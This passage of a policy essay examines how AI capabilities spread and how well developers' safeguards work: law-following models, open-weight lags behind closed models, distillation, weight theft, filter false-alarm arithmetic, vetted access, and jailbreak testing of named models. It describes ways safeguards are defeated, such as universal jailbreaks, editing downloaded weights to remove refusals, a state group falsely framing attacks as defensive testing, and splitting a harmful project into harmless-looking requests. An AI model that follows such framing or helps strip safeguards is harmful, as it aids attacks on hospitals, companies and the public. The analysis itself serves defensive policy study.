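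This secrecy could also hide deliberate harm. If the company that built a model cannot find out what the model did in a strike that officials call a mistake, it could not find out about a criminal order either.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

One proposed remedy is to build the limit into the AI model, so that it applies to presidents and chief executives as well as the public. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes the best-known version, proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues, in which an AI agent would refuse illegal actions even when they served the person it worked for. The proposal is modeled on agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Agency law developed on the assumption that these people have their own duty to obey the law. For example, an employee who commits fraud for an employer is still responsible for it. AI agents currently have no such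 duty, so a ruler who replaced his officials with AI would lose subordinates who could refuse his orders or be taken to court for following them.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) starts from the customer's interests and reaches a similar rule, that an agent should be loyal to its user except where that would break the law. It is more suspicious of developers, because an agent trained on a company's own idea of harmlessness may put the company's values ahead of the user's interests. On this view, Anthropic's extra restrictions are themselves a small abuse of control.

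The proposal is weaker against governments, because they write the law. The Pentagon asked for lawful uses only, so a model that only followed the law would have complied. Amodei's objection on surveillance was that the law had not caught up. In a dictatorship, a law-following model might help to arrest dissidents, because the arrests would be legal. The proposal is most useful against someone who has to break the law to take power, such as the leader of a coup in a democracy. Even then, the model needs accurate information about who is giving the order and why, and a conspirator can lie.

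Anthropic tries to do more than the law requires. On 22 January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training to explain how the model should behave and why. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The reasoning, as in *AI-Enabled Coups*, is that soldiers and officials could refuse, so AI that replaces them should be able to refuse too. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable to courts, elections or a free press, and whether the action is open or depends on secrecy.

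Claude's constitution limits Anthropic less than it appears to, because Anthropic wrote it and can rewrite it. Claude may decline an order, but it is also supposed to put human oversight first, so it should not sabotage its own retraining. Anthropic could in principle train the refusal away. The constitution also covers only general-access models, and the versions a government buys may follow other rules.

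Governments may not accept such a model in any case. The D.C. Circuit listed constitutional training among Anthropic's restrictions on Claude and accepted those restrictions as grounds for calling Claude a security risk. A general cannot fully count on an AI that might refuse an aspiring dictator, so no training method is likely to satisfy both military commanders and the people who want AI to be able to refuse.

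### Use behind closed doors

If a model's refusals are not enough, outsiders need to see how the people in control use it. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2026), Amos Toh argues that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. The 30-day government reviews described earlier happen before a release, so they do not cover a model that a company keeps for itself. AFPI, which supported the government in court, calls this a loophole because only company staff can use the most capable models.

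California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice already require frontier developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use of their AI models, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Washington policy institute IAPS. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate.

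These duties fall on developers, so a ministry that runs a purchased model on its own servers does not have to file such a report, although it may be the user with the most power to do harm. Reports also work poorly against intentional abuse, because a chief executive who plans to misuse a model will not report the plan. Logs that insiders cannot delete, independent auditors and protection for whistleblowers would be harder to evade. In a military setting, most of this oversight would have to happen in secret, under judges or legislators with security clearance.

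### Whether open access would be safer

Another answer to concentrated control is to publish model weights so that everybody can have the same AI. No government could then cut off a foreign hospital, and no company could keep a capability to itself. But repressive governments can download the weights too, and they gain much more from them than a dissident does because they also have police, prisons and large data centres.

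Governments also abuse publicly available products. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. The operators told the model it was doing defensive security testing, and it then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic could find the group only because the model ran through its own service. In this case a company's controls hindered a powerful state, which counts against the claim that such controls constrain only weak actors.

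The critics therefore make a better case about who should be bound than against coordination itself. A law that forbids a government to use AI for mass surveillance is also a shared limit, as is a clause that every developer puts in its military contracts. Governments can also make promises to each other, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have issued a statement on military AI.

Someone must be able to enforce such limits against the people in charge. American courts acted in this dispute, but slowly and inconsistently. In the California case, a judge suspended the measures within a month, but the final ruling took almost six months. A second court then allowed a parallel designation to stand. Congress could settle the underlying question more simply. The Pentagon insists on a right to all lawful uses, so a statute against AI-enabled mass surveillance of Americans would limit its use of every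 supplier's model at once, and no company would have to risk its business by refusing.

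## How fast dangerous capabilities spread beyond those who agree to limits

If every leading developer agreed to keep its best hacking or virology model behind identity checks, the agreement would hold attackers back only until someone outside it built, copied or stole an equally capable one. People who want control, people who want resilience and people who distrust whoever is in charge all make assumptions about how long that would take, and researchers can measure it at least roughly.

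### What a fixed capability costs

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the computing needed for a given level of ability falls. They combined scores from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on the computation F used in training and on the quality of the methods, b:

C = k log F + b

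Here k is the gain in capability from a given proportional increase in computation. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because Meta had trained each generation with a single recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wants only to keep capability C constant can therefore cut log F by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means dividing the computation F by e^1.77, or about 6.

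Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today, which almost no one can afford. If the computation needed falls sixfold each year and the price of computation does not change, training it would cost about $463,000 after three years and about $13,000, roughly the price of a used car, after five. Toner concludes from such falls in cost that strict nonproliferation cannot last.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three Llama generations give central estimates of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The figure is 9 when it follows the models with the most efficient methods instead of those with the highest scores.

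| Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost after three years | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million |
| 3-fold | $3.7 million | $410,000 |
| 6-fold | $463,000 | $13,000 |
| 9-fold | $137,000 | $1,700 |
| 50-fold | $800 | 32 cents |

The highest rate cannot hold for five years, because it would cut the cost of training a dangerous model to 32 cents. Ho and colleagues also assume that the rate is the same for small and large training runs, which they lacked the data to test.

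The estimate covers only the computation in the final training run. It leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, which make a first attempt more expensive. It also leaves out any fall in hardware prices. If computation also became 30% cheaper each year, the estimate would fall from $463,000 to about $159,000.

Ho and colleagues also excluded distilled models, which are trained partly using another developer's model. This may matter a lot. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, took about 11 times less computation than OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, and got about the same score. If the computation needed fell sixfold a year, the saving over that period would be only about 2.3 times. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and followers can also save computation by reading published research, so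 the difference does not prove copying. But it suggests that catching up can take much less computation than the general trend implies.

An attacker who downloads a finished model pays nothing for training, but does pay to run it for every attempt. The largest models are too big to run on a home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Renting the hardware is cheap, though. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on a simulated corporate network cost about $42. At that price, 11,000 successful attacks would cost as much as training the imagined model after three years.

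*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a higher cost for a harder task. GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, turned published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. A criminal business could afford that, though it is expensive for a prank.

### How far behind open-weight models are

As costs fall, more developers could match the leaders. The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how soon one of them does so and releases the model's weights publicly.

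*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before a model's weights became public a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high on an index of general ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was released on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, 175 days after a closed model had reached its score. The French company Mistral released Large 4 in late October. Counting to 3 December instead of to the release date, Large 4 must have been at least 93 days behind, because Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models that day and was itself 93 days behind.

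These lags are not unusual. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months.

General ability is only a rough guide to danger, so hacking tests matter more here. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short exercises. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The institute also tested models on simulated networks, including one where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There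 GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from a small set of networks. The result also doesn't show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

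In July nobody knew whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made that spring, but by December one had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's open-weight model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

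*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model matched closed models from the previous December in overall ability and from February in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an Epoch AI index of hacking tests.

| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag | Measured by |
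|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days | Raschka |
| Ergo | General | 175 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | about 5 months | AISI |

The results put the lag behind the frontier at two to seven months but agree on little else. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The lag also depends on the skill tested, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records one of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

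A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. Raschka puts Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, only 95 days behind in general ability. Yet *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on a test of building working cyberattacks, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Tests may also overstate the ability of open-weight models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores.

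None of this helps much if the older level is already dangerous. An attacker who needed a model as good as the best of June 2026 could download one in November, however far ahead the leaders had moved by then. That level is still limited in some ways. GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once on only 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, the best result the security firm Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

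### Independent training and published weights

A capability spreads most directly when another developer trains a model that has it. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. Ergo is an American example, and Large 4 is a French one. Most of these companies are trying to win customers rather than help attackers, but a model that writes good code has already learned much of what it needs for hacking.

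After training a capable model, a developer still has to publish the weights before an attacker can get them. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will publish. In the example of well-meaning developers with mistaken estimates, each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly publishing a harmful model. With seven developers, the chance that at least one does so is about 70%.

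*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined it, then released them under a licence that lets anyone use them. This shows that a developer outside any pact with American companies may still accept some delay, but two weeks is very little time for a defender who has to replace equipment.

### Copying from the leaders

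Distillation lets a developer skip part of the work by training on a stronger model's answers. The company that runs the stronger model can mistake the developer's questions for ordinary paid use, especially if they come from many accounts.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competitors. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had already reported in June that researchers at the security firm Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, did not respond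 to Axios.

People on both sides accept that distillation happens but disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress it explains. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, before the advisory, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

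If the American official is right, leading developers could lengthen the lag considerably by checking customers and sharing the names of suspicious accounts. A pause among the leaders would also be less fragile than falling costs suggest, because followers who depend on copying can catch up but would find it harder to go further. If distillation is a minor factor, both conclusions are much weaker. The figures above don't show how much distillation matters, because followers would be a few months behind whether they copied the leaders well or learned quickly on their own.

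Distillation trains one model on a stronger model's answers, so refusals help limit the worst harms. If the stronger model refuses to discuss how to make pathogens, the weaker model gains little of that knowledge directly, though it may still gain general skill in reasoning and planning.

Theft would remove the lag altogether. Barnett puts the weights of a leading open model at about one terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to a thousandth of that speed, copying would take about three months, which would give security staff far more time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a portable drive.

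Leaks have happened on a smaller scale. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone posted them on a public forum. A government or criminal group that stole a frontier model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and measurements of the lag would miss it because they cover only models that developers have published.

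### Why safeguards do not survive a download

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes five current practices: filtering the training data, training the model further so that it refuses dangerous requests, monitoring its use, controlling access, and testing before release. Once someone downloads a model, its developer can no longer monitor its use or control access to it, and testing can only inform the decision to release. Only data filtering and trained refusals can still restrict what a downloaded model does.

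Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests in a short final stage, after it has acquired its knowledge. The refusals are stored in the model's weights, the same numbers that hold its knowledge, so anyone who has the weights can change them to remove the refusals while the knowledge remains. The developer cannot lock the refusals in place, because a computer must read the weights to run the model, and anyone who can read a file can edit a copy of it. AISI concludes that refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights.

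Open-weight models often have few safeguards to remove. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro unaltered, and it refused none of the hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past those of the Claude models they tested. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but their result is consistent with what AISI and SaferAI found.

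A law requiring stronger refusals in open-weight models would therefore do little to stop a determined attacker. It might still stop casual users who run a model without modifying it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the training data is more promising, because removing a model's refusals cannot by itself recover knowledge the model never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, using automatic filters to remove text that could help with biological threats, and compared them with a model trained on the unfiltered data. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects but did as well on unrelated ones.

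The researchers then tried to put the missing knowledge back with further training. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models protected only by later safety training. Filtering also works on a model that anyone can download.

The main weakness of filtering dangerous information out of training data is that a model can still use that information when it is supplied with the question, as O'Brien and colleagues found. An attacker who can find the right papers, or connect the model to a search engine, regains some of the help that the filter removed. The attacker still has to know what to look for, which may be a serious obstacle for a novice but a small one for a trained biologist.

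The experiment also used small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, over 400 times fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering probably works better for pathogens than for hacking, because the specialised literature on pathogens is fairly distinct from other text, while hacking draws on the same knowledge as writing and repairing software. Few programmers would want a model trained without any of that knowledge.

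Filtering also depends on the developer choosing to do it. It doesn't affect models that are already public, and a follower that gathers its own data can leave the dangerous text in. But it restricts developers less than a ban on publishing would, because they can still give away a model that is useful for almost everything else. If governments want Z.ai, Mistral and Amazon to accept the same limit, filtering may be one of the easier ones to propose.

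### How long a lead each view needs

Resilience depends on having enough time to repair what attackers could exploit. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a few months at most, which is about the lag measured in the hacking tests. Toner hopes for a couple of years, at least 17 months longer than the measured lag. Even a few months can be useful. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models reached attackers. But repairing flaws takes longer than finding them, as the PHP repairs showed.

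For people who argue from the number of potential attackers, a delay prevents only the attacks that would have happened during it. In the earlier example, a billion users with no safeguards and no practical obstacles would produce ten catastrophes a year, so keeping the model private for the first six months would reduce the expected number over five years from 50 to 45. They need the lead to last until governments can stop dangerous models from being trained, and nobody expects to negotiate and enforce a treaty to do that in half a year.

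Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan needs the longest lead, because it aims to keep expert virology out of terrorists' hands permanently. A lead of months can't do that, and SaferAI's test gives little reason to expect a longer one in biology, since it put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the closed models there too. The plan therefore depends on persuading or compelling every capable developer to withhold its models' weights or remove the knowledge from them. It could still work for a capability that no open-weight model has yet, but each new developer makes that harder.

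Critics of concentrated power worry instead that the lead might be too long. The published figures understate it because, as Raschka notes, developers may reach a score privately before they release anything. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling access, and an open-weight equivalent appears five months later, the company's staff have had the capability for eight months before anyone else can use it without the company's permission.

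## How well refusals, filters and identity checks work at scale

As long as only hosted models have a dangerous capability, an attacker has to reach it through a developer's servers and get past the safeguards there. Developers and government testers have measured how long these safeguards delay an expert, but they know much less about how many real attackers give up.

### What happens to a request

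Suppose somebody asks a model to write a working attack on a known flaw in a hospital's appointment system. The person might be a criminal, or a consultant the hospital has hired to test its defences. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models the company released in July, describes the checks the request would go through.

OpenAI trains its models on real and invented requests to recognise what they should not help with, so they may refuse a dangerous request without extra software. But the models have also learned to be as helpful as they can, and a carefully worded request can get them to help.

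Meanwhile, a fast filter sorts each message by subject. Messages about recipes or tax returns need no further filtering, but this one is about hacking, so a slower and more capable filter reads the exchange, compares it with a written list of threats and blocks the answer if the risk is high. OpenAI's two stronger models also have a form of circuit breaker. If their internal activity resembles the start of a harmful answer, the system stops sending text to the user until a further check clears or blocks the answer. OpenAI trains the refusals and the filters separately so that they are less likely to have the same blind spots.

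Anthropic usually passes a blocked request to a weaker model. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it said that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer requests about hacking, biology or chemistry that the filters flagged, and that the user would see a notice. A consultant with a legitimate request still gets some help, and a criminal gets nothing he couldn't have got by asking Opus 4.8 directly.

The request also counts towards the account's history. If an account builds up enough risky activity, OpenAI may examine it more closely, sometimes with a human reviewer, and then apply stricter filters, cut off its access to certain capabilities or close it. This is harder when people use the model through another company's app, because thousands of users can look like one customer. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each user's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one person without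 shutting down the whole app.

The consultant can also prove his identity and apply for vetted access. If OpenAI accepts him, the filters allow more of his work, though OpenAI still monitors him and some requests stay off limits to everyone.

### How hard it is to find a general jailbreak

Testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on many different forbidden requests. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's filters caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases. At that rate, a single hacking request would get through about 19% of the time. But OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If the chance of getting through were independent for each exchange, three in a row would get through 0.7% of the time and five in a row 0.03%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection,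 because a technique that works on the first exchange will probably work on the rest.

The best evidence of progress comes from UK AISI, which tests AI models for the British government. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model, using an already public weakness. The later model took over seven hours and required a new technique. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Even so, it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

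The improvement was also uneven. Biology was much better defended than other subjects, and some recent systems still failed against basic techniques that anyone could find. More capable models were not noticeably safer, since differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack. UK AISI concludes that the effort a company puts into its defences matters most. A careless developer could therefore improve quickly if it chose to or if a law required it, but until it does, attackers can use its models instead.

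Safeguards against the use of AI for hacking had mixed results in 2026. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbreaks did not appear to weaken the model's hacking skills. OpenAI showed the testers the filter's written rules, its reasoning and its decision on each attempt, which a criminal would not see. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

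OpenAI also ran an automated search for jailbreaks, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia AI chip. With the filters off, the best jailbreak it found let the model solve 83% of the tasks in a hacking test. With the filters on, the model solved 10%. After OpenAI strengthened the filters, it solved none, but that result covers only this one jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about.

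Fable 5 held up better. Outside hackers spent over 1,000 hours on it under a bounty scheme without finding a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that none was known as of 30 June. However, UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short initial test. The results for the two companies' models are hard to compare because the testers had different amounts of time and may have had different access.

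Trained refusals have also improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later flagship model, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of these requests that gets past the model, before any filtering of its answers, has therefore fallen from 41% to 8.5%.

At $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time costs $1,400, which a ransomware gang could easily afford. The delay is worth more than that to the developer because the attacker has to spend those hours on the developer's servers, where each failed attempt may draw attention. The developer can also repair a hosted model, so a jailbreak may stop working soon after somebody notices it. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them so slow and costly to develop that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

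### A million false alarms

On a service that handles a billion requests a day, a filter can flag far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose one request in 10 million is malicious, or 100 a day. A filter that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would raise 99 true alarms and about a million false ones each day.

More generally, suppose a share q of all requests is malicious, and the filter catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The share of alarms that are true is then

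rq ÷ (rq + f(1 − q))

In this example, about 1 in 10,000 alarms is true. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each alarm, the company would need over 10,000 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. A filter that caught every malicious request would add only one true alarm a day, so the company gains far more by reducing false alarms.

One way to do this is to check only requests about a narrow subject. Suppose all 100 malicious requests are about pathogens, and one request in 10,000 touches on that subject. Of those 100,000 requests, one in 1,000 is malicious, 10,000 times the overall rate. The filter will make more mistakes on them, because a harmless question about viruses looks much more like a malicious request than a question about a recipe does. But even if it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it raises only about 5,000 false alarms. A slower filter can then check whatever the first one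 flags. The last row of the table assumes that this second filter keeps 95% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones.

| Arrangement | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter on every request | 99 | 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| One filter on requests about pathogens | 99 | 5,000 | about 50 |
| The same, followed by a second filter | 94 | 500 | about 6 |

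Six or seven reviewers could handle the alarms in the last row. The invented numbers leave out one important weakness. The first step has to recognise the subject, so a malicious request that doesn't appear to be about pathogens never reaches the later filters.

Account history improves the odds further. If 500 false alarms a day fell at random on 100 million accounts, only about one account would get two or more in a month, so a second alarm would be strong evidence of something other than chance. But false alarms are not random, and a virologist might set one off every working day. History therefore separates persistent users from unlucky ones, but the persistent users include professionals as well as criminals. Vetted access helps because once the virologists have moved to their own programme, repeated alarms among ordinary accounts have fewer innocent explanations.

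How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what it does with them. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If one session in a million were malicious, that could mean up to 50,000 flagged sessions for each malicious one. Users can tolerate this when the penalty is an answer from a slightly weaker model, but it would be unacceptable if each alarm led to a police report. A company can therefore block requests on weak evidence, but needs much stronger evidence to ban or report someone.

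### What caution costs

Developers can miss fewer malicious requests if they accept more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. This has affected biologists most. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers models up to Fable 5.2, the filters still catch a large fraction of questions on subjects such as virology and drug design. On the same page, Anthropic advises against using Fable models for professional biology research.

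OpenAI's trained refusals have become less strict in biology. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9% of harmless biology questions, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 and 69.6% for GPT-5.4. Its share of safe responses to the most dangerous questions was 94.3%, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. These scores are for the model without its filters. OpenAI made its filters for hacking much stricter. They now block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before, and OpenAI acknowledged that honest users would find this inconvenient.

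Filters also use computing power. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that an early version of their filter increased the computation needed to run a model by 23.7%. A successor in 2026 checked every exchange with a filter that needed little computation and sent only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. This took about a fortieth as much computation as using a more demanding filter throughout, so running costs are no longer a good reason for a large developer to go without filters.

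The loss of privacy is a more lasting drawback. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses, so that it can investigate jailbreaks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company admits that the policy has hurt its standing with customers. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests to make probing the filters more expensive, so a biologist whose legitimate question is blocked may still have to pay for it.

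### Requests that look innocent

Better filters cannot settle every case, because the same request can serve a good or bad purpose. Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four groups. It always tries to block the most harmful, such as building ransomware, and to allow the most ordinary, such as fixing errors in code. The other two groups are low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems, and high-risk requests, such as breaking into a network or building a working attack on a flaw.

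Security consultants imitate criminals every day as part of their high-risk work, and nothing in a request for such work proves that the system's owner has agreed to it. Anthropic therefore blocks these requests on Fable 5 for everyone until it can better limit them to people it knows are legitimate.

A harmful project is also hard to recognise when each part of it is harmless. Someone who buys a ladder, a torch and a pair of gloves from three shops has done nothing suspicious in any of them. Both companies now look for patterns across conversations, but some combinations of requests will look sinister by coincidence. A person who sends 300 requests in a month creates 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million groups of three.

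Splitting a project into separate requests takes knowledge, however. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, specific help with troubleshooting. A novice has to describe the problem to get that help, and the description may reveal the project. An expert knows which pieces are missing and can ask for them separately. This kind of evasion therefore favours the people who need the model least, although the model could still save them a great deal of time.

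### Who gets the stronger model

Since filters cannot identify the consultant, developers have started checking people and organisations instead. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. The company gave access to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Ordinary customers and defenders whom Anthropic hadn't selected had to wait.

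Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This suggests that Anthropic had better reason to restrict writing attacks than searching for flaws. The filters on Fable 5 roughly follow that division. They are meant to block attack-writing but permit much of the search for flaws that other available models could find anyway.

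Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with the filters on, and gave Glasswing partners the same model without the hacking filters, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, a government order led Anthropic to switch off both versions for everybody. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. It trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique over 99% of the time but also flags ordinary programming more often, and the government lifted the order on 30 June.

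Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the jailbreak minor, and there was no agreed standard for checking its judgement. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do rates 0 overall. If Anthropic's tests were right, the finding that took Fable 5 offline for over two weeks would probably have rated 0.

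The government then had a large say in who could use the version with fewer filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the government first approved Mythos 5 for American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. When Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, in September, only selected American organisations could use it, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

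According to the headline, UK AISI did not get to test that release in advance. This could weaken the safeguards for everyone, because UK AISI had come closer than any other known tester to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. eWeek points out that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix them before launch.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is open to more people, because it accepts individuals who verify their identity as well as organisations. It helps them with tasks such as analysing malicious software and checking that security fixes work. Individual members must turn on stronger account security to keep using the most capable models, since a stolen vetted account would be especially useful to a criminal. The company's biology programme admits only organisations, so a qualified scientist without an institution has no obvious way to get access.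 OpenAI is also restricting access for organisations and places it considers high-risk, which will exclude some honest defenders because of where they live.

A wider programme protects more hospitals and software projects, but also gives criminals more accounts to steal and more chances to pass as legitimate. Neither company has published how many applicants it wrongly accepted or rejected, so outsiders cannot tell which has balanced these effects better.

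### Prevention, delay or a record

The safeguards on the best-defended models probably stop a novice who wants help with a pathogen. A novice would need many answers, each of which has to pass a filter. Finding a way past the safeguards took a government expert seven hours, and a novice is unlikely to manage it in a few evenings. The evidence is indirect, because the published tests measure experts trying to break in rather than novices giving up. It also doesn't cover the worst-defended models, which a novice is free to try.

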